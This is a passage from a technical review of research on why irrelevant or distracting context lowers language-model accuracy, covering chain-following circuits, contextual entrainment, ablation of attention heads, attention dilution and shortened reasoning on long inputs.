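To explain the jump, Guo and colleagues reduced the chain-following method to three numbers. The first, $\alpha$, sets how strongly each child attends to its parent in the first layer. The other two, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, set how strongly the query responds to a match in the second and third layers. Write $g(u, M) = e^u / (e^u + M)$ for the share of attention that goes to a token with score $u$ when $M$ other tokens have a score of 0. The model is then:

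$$w_1 = g(\alpha, N), \qquad w_2 = g(\beta w_1, 2N), \qquad w_3 = g(\gamma w_1 w_2, 2N)$$

$w_1$ is the strength of the copying, $w_2$ is the share of the query's attention that reaches the right bridge, and $w_3$ is the share that reaches the right end. $N$ and $2N$ are the approximate numbers of competing tokens. Training reduces the loss $-\log g(30\,w_3, V)$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size.

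The products make the learning abrupt. Raising $\beta$ by 1 adds only 0.1 to the score of the right bridge when copying is weak ($w_1 = 0.1$), but nearly 1 when $w_1$ is close to 1. A larger $\gamma$ also does little until both earlier stages work. All three numbers therefore grow slowly at first, and then each one's growth speeds up the others.

That is what happened when the researchers trained the reduced model. Its loss hardly moved for about 1,000 steps, then fell suddenly as all three numbers rose together. It did not show the full transformer's gradual early improvement. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the guessing method causes the early improvement and the chain-following method causes the later, sudden improvement.

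The second claim is better supported, because chain-following alone produced a jump. The evidence for the first is weaker because the reduced model leaves out both the guessing method and everything else a transformer could learn, any of which might have contributed to the early improvement. The simulation also doesn't test whether guessing helps or delays the later method. A more direct experiment would block the guessing method in the full transformer during training and measure the effect on both stages.

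(The similar timing, about 800 steps and about 1,000, means little. The two models used different training algorithms with different learning rates.)

### Does Llama work the same way?

Guo and colleagues reasoned that if Llama 2 was stuck at the guessing stage, a little training should get it to follow chains instead. A model that follows chains should also handle more distractors than it saw in training. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 prompts, each with one target chain and one distractor chain, for 1,000 steps of four prompts, or about four passes through the data. They then tested it with up to five chains, averaging over 1,000 samples for each number of chains.

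Before fine-tuning, the model gave the correct end about the same probability as each distractor end. After fine-tuning, it gave the correct end a high probability even with five chains. Guessing among the ends would have capped that probability at 50% with two chains and 20% with five, so the model was no longer guessing.

The researchers did not trace the method inside Llama, so it is less certain what the model did instead. Like the sequential method, the doubling method would cope with extra chains. Reversing the order of the facts could distinguish the two. The doubling method needs "Ana Ben" to come before Cara's token, because a token can't attend to later ones. The sequential method works with either order, because the query comes last and can attend to both facts. Guo and colleagues always put the first hop first, so their tests can't show which method Llama used.

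Gemma-3-27B performed worse when Meng and colleagues reversed the two documents. This hints that the model doesn't use the sequential method, which should work equally well in either order. But whole documents are much messier than pairs of names, and reversing them could hurt performance for other reasons.

The comparison of how the two models guess is also based on behaviour alone. Equal probabilities for the two ends don't prove that Llama cancels out the bridge entities as the small model does. In some templates, it could identify the ends by their category instead. For example, the species template breaks off after "is classified under the family", and only the end entities are families. This can't explain the result for the kinship templates, where every entity is a person and the probability still halved.

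### Chains in other trained models

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) examined the internals of a larger transformer in more detail. It has 12 layers with eight heads each, and they trained it on short programs. Each program has 16 assignments, such as "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", followed by a request for the value of one variable. The answer is one to four hops away, and the other assignments include distractor chains, some of which branch off from the chain that leads to the answer.

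This model also went through a shortcut stage. At first it had learned only that the answer is a digit, and its accuracy was 12%. Accuracy then jumped to 56%, mainly because the model answered with the number on the first or second line. That worked fairly often because long chains tended to start near the top. Later in training, accuracy jumped to 99% and eventually passed 99.9%.

To trace the final method, Wu and colleagues ran each program a second time with a different number at the start of the relevant chain, say 3 instead of 8. They then copied individual internal vectors from the second run into the first. If the answer changed from 8 to 3, the copied vector was carrying the number. In most programs, the number moved along the chain, from the 8 to the "b" in "q = b", then to the "q" in "z = q", and finally to the request. The heads mainly responsible for the first hop were different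 from those for later hops, though one head served both the second and the third.

This is stronger evidence of cause than the three-parameter model gives, because the researchers changed the trained network. It also suggests a different method from the one in Guo and colleagues' model, which starts from the query and retrieves the bridge, then the end. Here, the value moves towards the query through lines that the model processes before it reaches the question, so the model presumably has to carry values along the irrelevant chains too.

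The order of the facts may explain the difference. A program can only refer to variables it has already defined, so the answer comes first and the model can pass it on to later variables. In "Ana Ben … Ben Cara", Cara has not appeared yet when the model reads that Ana's child is Ben.

Wu and colleagues also found that the model still used the shortcut. When the answer was on the first line of a multi-hop program, the model often moved the number straight to the final position without passing it along the chain. So even a model with near-perfect accuracy may not follow the chain every time.

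Pretrained language models also contain small circuits, though larger than three heads. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) examined how a model tracks which object is in which box. Of the model's 672 heads, 38 were enough to reach 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads.

Musat and colleagues trained deeper attention-only transformers on two-hop lookups and extracted the circuits automatically. Besides the necessary parts, the circuits had a few extra parts that reduced attention to irrelevant tokens. These improved accuracy only slightly, so the basic lookups already did most of the filtering.

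### Newer models, and models that write out their steps

Some transformers can follow the right chain without guessing. In Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer immediately, using tables in the prompt that listed every possible entry for each hop, so nearly all the entries were irrelevant to any given question. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model solved every two-hop and three-hop problem and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. The lookups were exact text matches, so this was a fairly clean test of the ability that the 7B and 8B base models lacked.

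Most models now write out their reasoning, so they no longer need an extra layer for every hop. Once a model has written that Ana's child is Ben, "Ben" is a token in its context, and the second hop becomes a single lookup. *Iteration Head* (2024) describes a circuit in the first two attention layers that can repeat a calculation any number of times this way, as long as the model writes each intermediate result.

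Elimination also fails when a model writes out its steps. The correct completion of "Ana's child is" is Ben, but Ben is a bridge entity, and elimination suppresses those. A model that relied on it would write Cara or Finn. To write correct steps, a model needs at least the single lookup.

Each written hop uses the same lookup and has the same weakness. The model must still choose among facts of the same form, and a second Ana would still split the attention. Errors can also spread in a new way. If the model wrongly writes that Ana's child is Eli, the next lookup can work perfectly and still return the wrong answer, Finn.

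Guessing between complete chains therefore can't be the main reason distractors hurt models that write out their steps. Distractors also lowered accuracy in the GSM-DC arithmetic problems, where the models wrote full solutions. In those problems, the model has to match names and also decide which quantity to calculate next. It can't determine by lookup alone whether a sum is needed, even if it retrieves the right quantities for it.

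## How words already in the context pull the answer towards them

A distractor may also do harm even if it doesn't form a chain that the model could confuse with the right one. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that language models give a higher probability to words that have already appeared in the context, even a random word unrelated to the question. They call this contextual entrainment. In principle, it could affect every hop of a written solution, because the model chooses words at each one.

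### Four kinds of context

Niu and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and 13B, and Llama 3.1 8B with and without instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. They used 15 types of fact, such as capital cities and the colours of fruit, and asked for one missing word. Before the question they put one of four contexts. If the question is what colour mangoes are on the inside, these could be:

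- Related: "On the inside, bananas are white."
- Irrelevant: "The capital of Canada is Ottawa."
- Random: the single word "Promotion".
- Counterfactual: "On the inside, bananas are green."

The correct answer is "orange", and the distracting words are "white", "Ottawa", "Promotion" and "green". The researchers compared the model's probability and logit for each word with and without the context. A logit is the raw score that the softmax function turns into a probability. Raising a word's logit by 1 makes it about 2.7 times as likely relative to any word whose logit stays the same. The table shows the averages for Llama 3.1 8B.

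| Context | Distracting word's logit | Distracting word's probability | Correct word's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 8.9 → 13.0 | 0.5% → 3% | 39% → 47% |
| Irrelevant | 3.1 → 8.0 | 0.008% → 0.25% | 38% → 35% |
| Random | 3.2 → 7.2 | 0.03% → 0.35% | 38% → 34% |

Irrelevant and random contexts made the distracting word roughly 10 to 100 times more likely in all five models. Related contexts made it four to seven times more likely, from a higher starting probability.

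In one example, Llama 3.1 8B had to complete "Greece is located on the continent of". It answered confidently without any context, but adding the sentence "Japan is in Asia", or just the word "Asia", pulled it towards "Asia". On similar questions about the continents of famous landmarks, a related sentence raised the average probability of the wrong continent from 0.9% to 7% and lowered that of the right one from 36% to 28%.

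### Why the answer often stays the same

A word can become 30 times more likely and still be very unlikely. After an irrelevant sentence, the distracting word had a probability of 0.25%, against 35% for the correct one. On the questions about capital cities, the context moved the distracting word's average rank from about 1,757th to about 38th. The correct word ranked first throughout, so a model that always picks its top word would have given the same answers.

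The boost matters more when the distracting word was already plausible. Related context raised the distracting word's logit slightly less than irrelevant context did (4.1 against 4.9). But "white", unlike "Ottawa", is a possible answer to a question about colour, so it ranks much higher before the boost. This may partly explain why distractors that resemble the useful facts do more harm.

The table also suggests that entrainment explains only part of the correct word's loss. In the random condition, the correct word lost four or five percentage points, while the random word gained only about 0.3. The context had no other content that could have gained the rest, so most of the loss must have another cause.

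### Helpful sentences and false ones

Related context also raised the probability of the correct word. Asked to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama 3.1 8B favoured "love" and "football". After a sentence about Russian being the primary language of Russia, it favoured "Spanish". Niu and colleagues conclude that a related sentence can clarify what the question means. That seems right for currencies, where related sentences raised the correct answer from 19% to 51% and irrelevant ones had no effect. But for languages, irrelevant sentences helped as much as related ones, raising the correct answer from 23% to 56%. Perhaps any plain factual sentence makes endings like "love" less likely.

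False statements had a larger effect than true ones. Before the question about Greece, "Japan is in Africa" raised "Africa" by more than "Japan is in Asia" raised "Asia". The false statement is about Japan, so it doesn't contradict any fact about Greece.

The result may not extend to false statements about the subject of the question. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) put statements such as "The capital of Germany is Munich" before asking for the capital of Germany. In the smallest Cerebras-GPT model, with 111 million parameters, these false statements raised the wrong word's logit by 9.7, while related true statements raised it by 7.1. In the largest, with 13 billion, false statements raised it by 2.3 and related true statements by 3.9.

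Irrelevant material, by contrast, had a larger effect on larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, the boost from irrelevant sentences grew from 3.0 to 4.6, and the boost from random words from 0.8 to 2.0. The Pythia family showed the same pattern. Larger models in these families were therefore less influenced by false claims but more influenced by irrelevant text. Both families date from 2023, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

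### How entrainment differs from induction copying

Induction heads also copy from the context, but only when an earlier token repeats. If the text contains "Ana Ben" and then "Ana" again, they make "Ben" more likely. Entrainment doesn't require this repetition. When the only context is "Promotion", nothing in it matches the end of the question, but "Promotion" still becomes more likely.

The random condition is the clearest evidence for this distinction. In the related condition, the context and the question often share a template such as "The capital of … is", so induction heads could account for some of the boost.

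Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, tested the role of the cue more directly. They removed the earlier matching cue but left the word the model might copy, its position and the end of the prompt unchanged. Copying weakened but didn't disappear. The same attention heads could copy with or without a cue, so induction and cue-free copying are better understood as two behaviours than as two groups of heads.

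Repeating a word more often doesn't always strengthen its pull. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, repeated a word up to 30 times and measured its probability in a new clause that followed. The probability typically rose and then fell with more copies. In Qwen2.5-14B, the average probability was 22% after three copies and 7% after 30. A puzzle usually mentions a name only a few times, which is below or near the peak for most of the 13 models tested. Extra mentions in a puzzle might well strengthen the pull, though long conversations could be different.

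### Finding the responsible heads by switching them off

A head that attends to a distracting word doesn't necessarily cause the error. A better test is ablation, in which researchers switch the head off and see whether the effect goes away. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, and Niu and colleagues wanted to find a small group that together produces entrainment. Testing each head alone could miss such a group, and testing every combination would be impossible.

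They used a method called differentiable masking. It gives each head a switch that multiplies the head's output by 0 or 1. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, needs quantities that change smoothly, so the method learns a probability for each switch. It samples a setting from these probabilities and uses a smooth approximation to work out how to adjust them. The model's own weights stay fixed. In effect, the search minimises:

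$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\text{distracting}} - \ell_{\text{correct}} + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

Here $\ell$ is a word's logit, $n$ is the number of heads, and $p_i$ is the probability of switching off head $i$. The first two terms reward a wider gap between the correct word and the distracting word. The last term penalises switching off many heads, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

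The researchers ran a separate search for each type of fact and tested the result on questions that the search had not used. Each search selected between 30 and 110 heads, about 3% to 11% of the total. The one for capital cities selected 36, and turning these off reduced the amount by which the context raised the distracting word's logit from 4.2 to 0.1.

In one test, the context claimed that Germany's capital is Moscow, and the question asked for Nigeria's capital. "Berlin" and "Moscow" ranked second and fourth among the model's answers, and switching off the heads moved them down to 53rd and 68th. The heads must do more than repeat words from the context, because they also promoted "Berlin", which is associated with the context but never appeared in it.

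Different groups of heads can perform the same function. Five repeats of the search on capital cities each selected 60 to 96 heads, and any two of these sets shared 32% to 55% of their combined heads. Random sets would share 3% to 5%, so the overlap is much too large to be due to chance.

Switching off the 36 heads did little damage to arithmetic, spelling correction and translation. Accuracy fell by at most three percentage points when the researchers accepted a correct answer anywhere in the model's top three. The results for recalling other facts are harder to trust, because the paper reports that top-three and top-ten accuracy were identical for each of the 15 types of fact once the heads were off, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Top-one accuracy fell from 72% to 55% for the countries of landmarks and rose from 37% to 60% for languages, but Niu and colleagues consider that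 measure unstable because some questions have several correct answers.

### From words to whole sentences

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the idea to whole sentences, testing 26 models. In their example, the context states that Paris is part of France, and the model is asked which country Tokyo is in. They measured how likely the model was to reply with the sentence about Paris. On factual questions, the context made each token of such a sentence about 7.5 times more likely, averaged over six models. The pattern was the same for opinion questions.

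The result agrees with the first paper, but it mixes entrainment with induction. Liu and Chu score the sentence by feeding it to the model one token at a time. After the second "Paris is", the context contains the kind of repeated prefix that induction heads use.

When the models could answer freely, the context did change their answers. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 79% accuracy to 45% after a true sentence about something else, and to 22% after a false sentence about the subject of the question. The instruction-tuned version fell from 79% to 73% and 55%. The false sentences are a doubtful test of distraction, since a model that answers "France" after reading that Tokyo is part of France may be accepting what the prompt states.

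The trend with model size only partly matches the one in *Better and Worse with Scale*. Entrainment to true sentences shrank as models grew, but entrainment to false ones rose slightly. Niu and colleagues had found no difference between their smaller and larger models.

### Does each kind of fact have its own heads?

Niu and colleagues concluded that entrainment heads are specific to a type of fact, because each search selected a different set. But their results also showed some sharing between types. Switching off the heads for capital cities widened the gap between the correct and the distracting word for all 14 other types. This worked almost as well for largest cities as switching off that type's own heads, but much less well for products and their makers.

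Liu and Chu ran 16 such searches for each of six models and kept the heads that at least half of them selected. These shared heads made up 2% to 4% of the total. The table compares switching them off with switching off each type's own heads. Entrainment is the average rise in log-probability per token, and the context is a true sentence about something else.

| Heads switched off | Entrainment | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with context |
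|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 78% | 61% |
| Random heads | 2.01 | 73% | 59% |
| Shared heads | 1.11 | 75% | 65% |
| Each type's own heads | 0.05 | 71% | 62% |

Ablating the same number of random heads had no effect on entrainment, so the choice of heads matters. Ablating the shared heads removed nearly all the entrainment but raised accuracy with context by only about one point. Some of the benefit may be hidden, because this ablation also damaged the model's ability to answer without context. Even so, a gap of about nine points remained between accuracy with and without context, so entrainment to the sentence explains at most part of the lost accuracy.

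Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, studied the same question with 19 types of fact, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. A typical prompt stated that the capital of Japan is Tokyo and then asked for the capital of China. They kept only cases where the extra sentence had clearly narrowed the gap between the right and the wrong answer. They then searched for the attention heads behind this effect, both across all 19 types together and within single types. Switching off the top 80 heads from the combined search restored the gap about as well as switching off 80 heads chosen for the type in question, while switching off random heads did not help.

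They report that 75 of the 80 shared heads also turned up in at least one of the single-type searches, but about 63 would turn up if 19 searches each picked 80 heads at random. The average overlap is better evidence, because a single-type search found about 33 of the shared heads on average, compared with about 6 by chance.

However, heads from one type still worked best on that type, less well on similar types and worst on unrelated ones. Zheng and Shi therefore describe a shared core of heads with more specialised heads around it. This fits all three sets of results better than a separate circuit for each type.

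Removing the shared heads also did less harm on questions without distractors. Top-three accuracy on these was 83% for the intact model, 84% without the shared heads and 72% without the 80 heads chosen for capital cities. The drop to 72% casts further doubt on the first paper's claim that removing such heads barely affects the recall of other facts, although the two studies removed different numbers of heads.

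Setting a head's output to zero can disrupt a model in ways unrelated to copying. As a less disruptive test, Zheng and Shi replaced the shared heads' outputs with those from the same question without the distractor. This recovered 60% of the lost gap, compared with 7% for heads that the searches rarely selected.

### From one fact to several hops

Entrainment should make names from a distractor chain, or from an earlier problem, more likely at each hop. When a model writes "Ana's child is", for example, the sentences about Dora's family should make "Eli" and "Finn" more likely. A wrong name that the model wrote itself should get the same boost. There seems to be no direct test of this. The entrainment experiments use single-fact questions, and the multi-hop experiments don't separate the effect of a name's presence from the effect of its place in a chain.

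Whether entrainment favours the wrong answer also depends partly on whether the right answer is in the context. In the question about Greece, the wrong answer is in the context and the right one isn't. In the family puzzle, "Ben" and "Eli" are both in the context and should get a similar boost, so entrainment alone gives no reason to prefer "Eli". Entrainment might matter more in arithmetic, where the next number often has to be calculated. In the problem about Maria's soap, the correct answer of $48 appears nowhere in the text, while the neighbour's ten months do.

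The closest measurement is the two-chain test by Guo and colleagues. Entrainment may have contributed to the drop in accuracy there, but it would have made every name in the added chain more likely, and nearly all the increase went to the name at the end of that chain. Guessing between the final names of the two chains explains this pattern much better.

Other experiments have found competing signals in multi-hop problems without attributing them to entrainment. According to *Back Attention* (2025), models answering two-hop questions from memory sometimes rank the bridge entity above the final answer. The bridge isn't in the prompt, so entrainment can't be the reason. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) describes attention heads that override a correct prediction in problems with many hops. Removing these heads restored the correct answer, and the paper proposes that they follow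 local patterns in the text.

Kukreja and colleagues report the closest ablation test on multi-step problems in *The Intrusion Pathway*. They looked for heads that both attend to irrelevant text and contribute less to the correct answer. None of the top 20 belonged to the entrainment set. These heads did promote words related to the distractor, but the correct answer lost support mainly because they drew less from the question. This could explain why the correct word lost more probability in the random condition than the random word gained.

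The researchers chose about ten such heads per model using questions about single facts, and blocked their attention to the context at the position where the model predicts its next token. In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors on GSM-DC, 59% on the arithmetic problems with one irrelevant sentence, and 49% on HotpotQA. Heads found with single-fact questions can therefore affect accuracy on multi-step problems, which makes it more plausible that entrainment heads do too. Switching off the entrainment heads on the same problems would show how much of the loss comes from copying.

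## Unrelated text and solved problems placed before the question

A single stray word can cause contextual entrainment, and real inputs often contain much more unrelated material. A user may change the subject halfway through a conversation, or a search tool may put pages of documents before the question. Language models often become less accurate in these cases, even though the problem is unchanged and a person could skip the unrelated text. Possible reasons include the extra length, competition for attention, and a change in how thoroughly the model reasons.

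### Eleven test sets with something added

Lee and colleagues tested seven reasoning models on 2,766 questions. They gave the models each question alone, after a random document, after a random conversation and after a hard negative. In ten of the eleven test sets, most of the added texts were longer than 12,000 tokens.

Two of the test sets, MuSiQue and MultihopRAG, contain multi-hop questions that the model answers from documents. Their hard negatives came with the original test sets. The table lists the MuSiQue score first and the MultihopRAG score second.

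| Model | Nothing added | Random document | Random conversation | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 / 84 | 85 / 81 | 85 / 83 | 37 / 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82 / 77 | 74 / 74 | 69 / 71 | 46 / 31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 / 70 | 69 / 41 | 72 / 65 | 67 / 63 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85 / 77 | 74 / 74 | 69 / 71 | 64 / 72 |
| Qwen3-30B | 75 / 65 | 64 / 60 | 64 / 62 | 22 / 28 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70 / 76 | 68 / 66 | 60 / 62 | 16 / 29 |
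| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60 / 73 | 45 / 71 | 47 / 61 | 8 / 26 |

Random material usually lowered scores by 1 to 16 points. The exception was DeepSeek-R1, which lost 29 points on MultihopRAG when a random document preceded the question. Hard negatives lowered the scores of five of the seven models by more than 35 points on both test sets, while DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b lost much less. These losses are large, given that the researchers generally gave a model eight attempts and counted a question as solved if any succeeded.

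The paper's headline figure, a drop of about 80%, is less informative. It is the drop in R1-Distill-Llama-8B's average score with hard negatives, and that average is a harmonic mean, which a single very low score can lower a lot. The model's score on one set of customer-service tasks fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average over the eleven test sets, the drop is about 45% for hard negatives, and 25% instead of the reported 64% for random documents.

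The paper also attributes some losses to random text that hard negatives caused. According to its prose, random distractors lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on BBQ, a test of social bias, from 94 to 60.5, and DeepSeek-R1's from 93 to 33.7. The results table lists those lower scores under hard negatives. The two models scored 90 and 87 after random documents, and 84 and 85 after random conversations.

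Two further tests suggest that the content of the added text matters as well as its length. In one, accuracy fell as the added text became more similar to the question. In the other, Lee and colleagues mixed several kinds of distractor while keeping the total length constant, and the mixture lowered accuracy more than any single kind did.

### After an unrelated conversation

Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context*, put 4,000 to 64,000 tokens of conversation before difficult multiple-choice science questions. In one version, the earlier turns were real chats between users and other chatbots. At the longer lengths, these chats lowered the six models' accuracy by about 3.5% to 13% in relative terms. Most of the loss had already appeared at the shorter lengths. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 52% to 45% after 4,000 tokens of chat and was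 46% after 64,000.

In the other version, the earlier turns were exam questions with their answers filled in. This version produced the largest relative fall in accuracy in the paper, 73%. Gemini Flash fell from 48% to 13% when the earlier questions were about subjects like history and law and the instructions appeared only once, at the very top. Guessing among the four options would have scored 25%. Hankache and colleagues read the responses and found that the main problem was formatting. Models often chose the right option but wrote it in a form that the scoring program did not recognise, so most of the fall was probably not a failure of reasoning. With the instructions repeated just before the question, Gemini Flash scored 44%, and no model lost more than 15% of its accuracy.

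Solved problems from a different task don't always lower accuracy. Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, gave models six film reviews, each labelled with its sentiment, before each abstract algebra question. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 9%, but Mistral-7B's, a small open model, rose by 12%.

### Copying the facts and missing the answer

To test whether models do worse after long text because they can no longer find the facts, Du and colleagues asked them to copy out the problem word for word. With about 30,000 tokens of irrelevant text in the input, Llama-3.1-8B copied 970 of 1,000 exam problems perfectly, matching its record on the short versions, but its accuracy in solving the problems was 24% lower than on the short versions.

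The same thing happened on a very simple task. The input gave the values of 50 variables, and the model had to add three of them. At about 7,000 tokens, Llama's accuracy had fallen from 96% to under 40%, while its copying score had fallen by only about 8%.

In one of their multi-hop examples, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, x3 is x2 plus 46, and the model is asked for x3. Normally it answers 146. With 25,000 blank spaces before the question, it restated the facts, wrote that x2 equals 100, and then concluded that it could not determine x3 because it did not have the value of x2. It had found the intermediate value but failed to use it for the next hop.

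This is good evidence that the facts were still accessible. It doesn't rule out every retrieval failure, because the models copied the facts and solved the problems in separate runs. A model that can retrieve a fact when asked to copy it may still fail to retrieve it while solving the problem.

The larger commercial models did better. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o still added the variables perfectly but lost about 7 points on GSM8K, where Gemini 2.0 gained about 6. Claude lost most of its accuracy on the exam questions, but its results are hard to trust because the paper gives it identical figures on the variable sums and a programming test. Blank space is also a questionable filler because it lowered accuracy much more than other neutral text did in Liu's experiments.

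Du and colleagues then tried removing the long text. The model copied out the relevant facts, then answered the question from a new prompt containing only those facts and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the original input, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 36% to 67%. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on two sets of document questions. The method also raised Mistral's accuracy from 71% to 76% when the input had no essays, so some of the benefit came from the copying step.

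### Attention dilution

Long inputs can also weaken attention to the facts, even if no single irrelevant token is a serious competitor. Suppose that the one token the model needs has a score $g$ higher than each of $n$ irrelevant tokens. The softmax formula then gives the needed token a weight of

$$w = \frac{e^{g}}{e^{g} + n}$$

With $g = 5$, increasing $n$ from 100, as in the earlier example, to 10,000 lowers the weight from 0.60 to 0.015. In this effect, known as attention dilution, the needed token still has by far the highest score, but the other tokens together receive almost all the attention.

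Solving for $g$ shows how much larger the advantage has to be in a longer input:

$$g = \ln n + \ln\frac{w}{1-w}$$

To keep the same weight, the needed token must score 2.3 points higher each time $n$ grows tenfold. With 10,000 irrelevant tokens, a weight of 0.60 would require an advantage of 9.6 instead of 5.

Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, proved an equivalent limit for a single attention layer. They also showed why writing more reasoning may not help. Each new token collects information through the same attention, so if the evidence has a weight of 0.015, the token receives very little information from it.

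Their remedy is to train the model briefly on the text it is reading, changing only the matrices that produce the queries, so that the queries can match the right tokens more strongly. This raised the average score of Qwen3-4B by 12.6 and 14.1 points on two collections of long-text tasks. The gain is consistent with dilution being the problem, but training on a text could also help in other ways.

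Dilution should be worse for a model that makes two hops without writing anything down. In the three-number model of chain-following by Guo and colleagues, a weak first lookup also lowers the score available to the second. If copying is perfect and a full match scores 8, then with 100 competing tokens the correct bridge gets 97% of the attention and the correct end gets 96%. With 10,000, the bridge gets 23% and the end gets less than 0.1%. A model that writes down the bridge avoids this problem because its second lookup can start from a complete name.

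### What the formula leaves out

The formula is for evidence that is a single token, but a useful passage may have a hundred. If 100 relevant tokens each have an advantage of 5 over 10,000 irrelevant ones, they get 60% of the attention in total, the same share as one relevant token among 100 irrelevant ones. Dilution therefore depends more on the ratio of irrelevant to relevant text than on the total length.

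It also assumes that all irrelevant tokens score the same. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) measured the scores in the small share of Llama-3.1-8B's attention heads that retrieve information from the context. The evidence scored 7 to 10 points higher than filler about green grass and blue sky, but only 2 to 3 points higher than passages on the question's topic that did not contain the answer. The two gaps differed by 5.83 points on average, so one token from an on-topic passage takes as much attention as about 340 filler tokens.

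Attention scores also vary by chance, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that a longer input is more likely to contain an irrelevant token that matches the query well. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) describes how attention can fail either because one irrelevant token outscores the relevant ones or because the combined weight of many weaker matches draws attention away from them.

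Real models also have many heads and layers, and they don't have to use the standard softmax. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies all the scores by $s \ln N$, where $N$ is the number of tokens and $s$ is a constant. A token whose original score is higher by $g$ then gets $N^{sg}$ times the weight of a competing token, instead of $e^g$ times, and this ratio grows faster than the number of competing tokens whenever $sg$ is greater than 1. The attention function in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero, so adding more of them doesn't change the weights of the other tokens.

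Sharpening a model's attention after training is less promising. Gao and colleagues divided all of Llama's attention scores by 0.9, which widens the gaps between them, and accuracy fell. They suggest that the model had learned to work with the original scores.

Some evidence suggests that models attend more to distractors when they fail. Lee and colleagues added a distracting sentence to simple arithmetic questions and gave them to Qwen3-4B. In a question that mentioned a cat and a dog, for example, the added sentence gave a 46% probability that the animals had certain weights. The model attended much more to the distracting sentences in the questions it got wrong. This attention may have caused the errors, or the model may instead have attended more to the distracting sentence because it was already failing to solve the question. Kukreja and colleagues provide better evidence that attention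 causes errors, because blocking certain heads' attention restored accuracy in their experiment.

### Is it the content or the length that filtering removes?

Gao and colleagues also tested the effect of removing irrelevant passages from a very long input. They first kept the length at 128,000 tokens and replaced more and more of the filler with look-alike passages. The first few look-alikes caused much of the damage. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, the first 10% caused 58% of the total loss. The dilution formula predicts this pattern if a few strong competitors can already take most of the attention.

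Gao and colleagues then shortened two kinds of input, each about 131,000 tokens long. They removed look-alikes from the first, which started as 80% look-alikes, and random passages from the second, which started as 80% random passages. Down to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose by about the same amount for both. The gains differed only at 27,000 tokens, when look-alikes made up 3% of the first input and 97% of the second. They conclude that most of the gain from ordinary filtering comes from shortening the input.

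Dilution doesn't easily explain the second case. The input kept about 26,000 tokens of look-alikes throughout, while the random text fell from about 105,000 tokens to under 1,000. If random passages draw attention as weakly as the filler did, removing them would free only about 1% of the attention. Yet accuracy rose as much as when the researchers removed look-alikes. Either random passages draw attention much more strongly than filler, or long inputs also do harm in some other way.

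### Shorter reasoning on the same problem

Another possibility is that unrelated text changes how long a model works on a problem. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave five reasoning models the same problems under four conditions:

- Alone: the message contains only the problem.
- Paired: the message contains two independent problems, and the model has to solve both.
- After Shakespeare: 64,000 tokens of plays, labelled "Old data", come before the problem.
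- Second turn: the problem follows a different problem in the same conversation.

The first problem set contained 400 olympiad mathematics questions. The "Alone" column gives accuracy and average reasoning trace length. The other columns give the changes from those values, first in accuracy (in percentage points) and then in trace length. For the paired condition, trace length is per problem.

| Model | Alone | Paired | After Shakespeare | Second turn |
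|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5%, 28,771 tokens | −12.1 / −30% | −6.7 / −43% | −7.5 / −40% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7%, 9,240 tokens | −19.9 / −39% | −5.7 / −32% | −1.7 / −19% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8%, 24,180 tokens | −9.8 / −28% | −9.8 / −51% | −4.5 / −18% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8%, 23,090 tokens | −15.8 / −41% | −2.5 / −14% | −0.3 / −6% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8%, 29,615 tokens | −9.8 / −34% | −4.0 / −21% | −2.0 / +3% |

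The second set was GPQA-Diamond, which contains 198 graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Alone | Paired | After Shakespeare | Second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1%, 12,364 tokens | −1.5 / −41% | −3.0 / −44% | −1.3 / −62% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.1%, 3,638 tokens | −4.3 / −39% | −1.5 / −44% | −5.6 / −63% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.3%, 10,762 tokens | −14.3 / −31% | −20.7 / −66% | −5.8 / −58% |
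| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6%, 12,927 tokens | −0.2 / −39% | 0.0 / −16% | −0.9 / −74% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 81.6%, 11,121 tokens | −10.9 / −31% | −3.6 / −31% | −8.4 / −58% |

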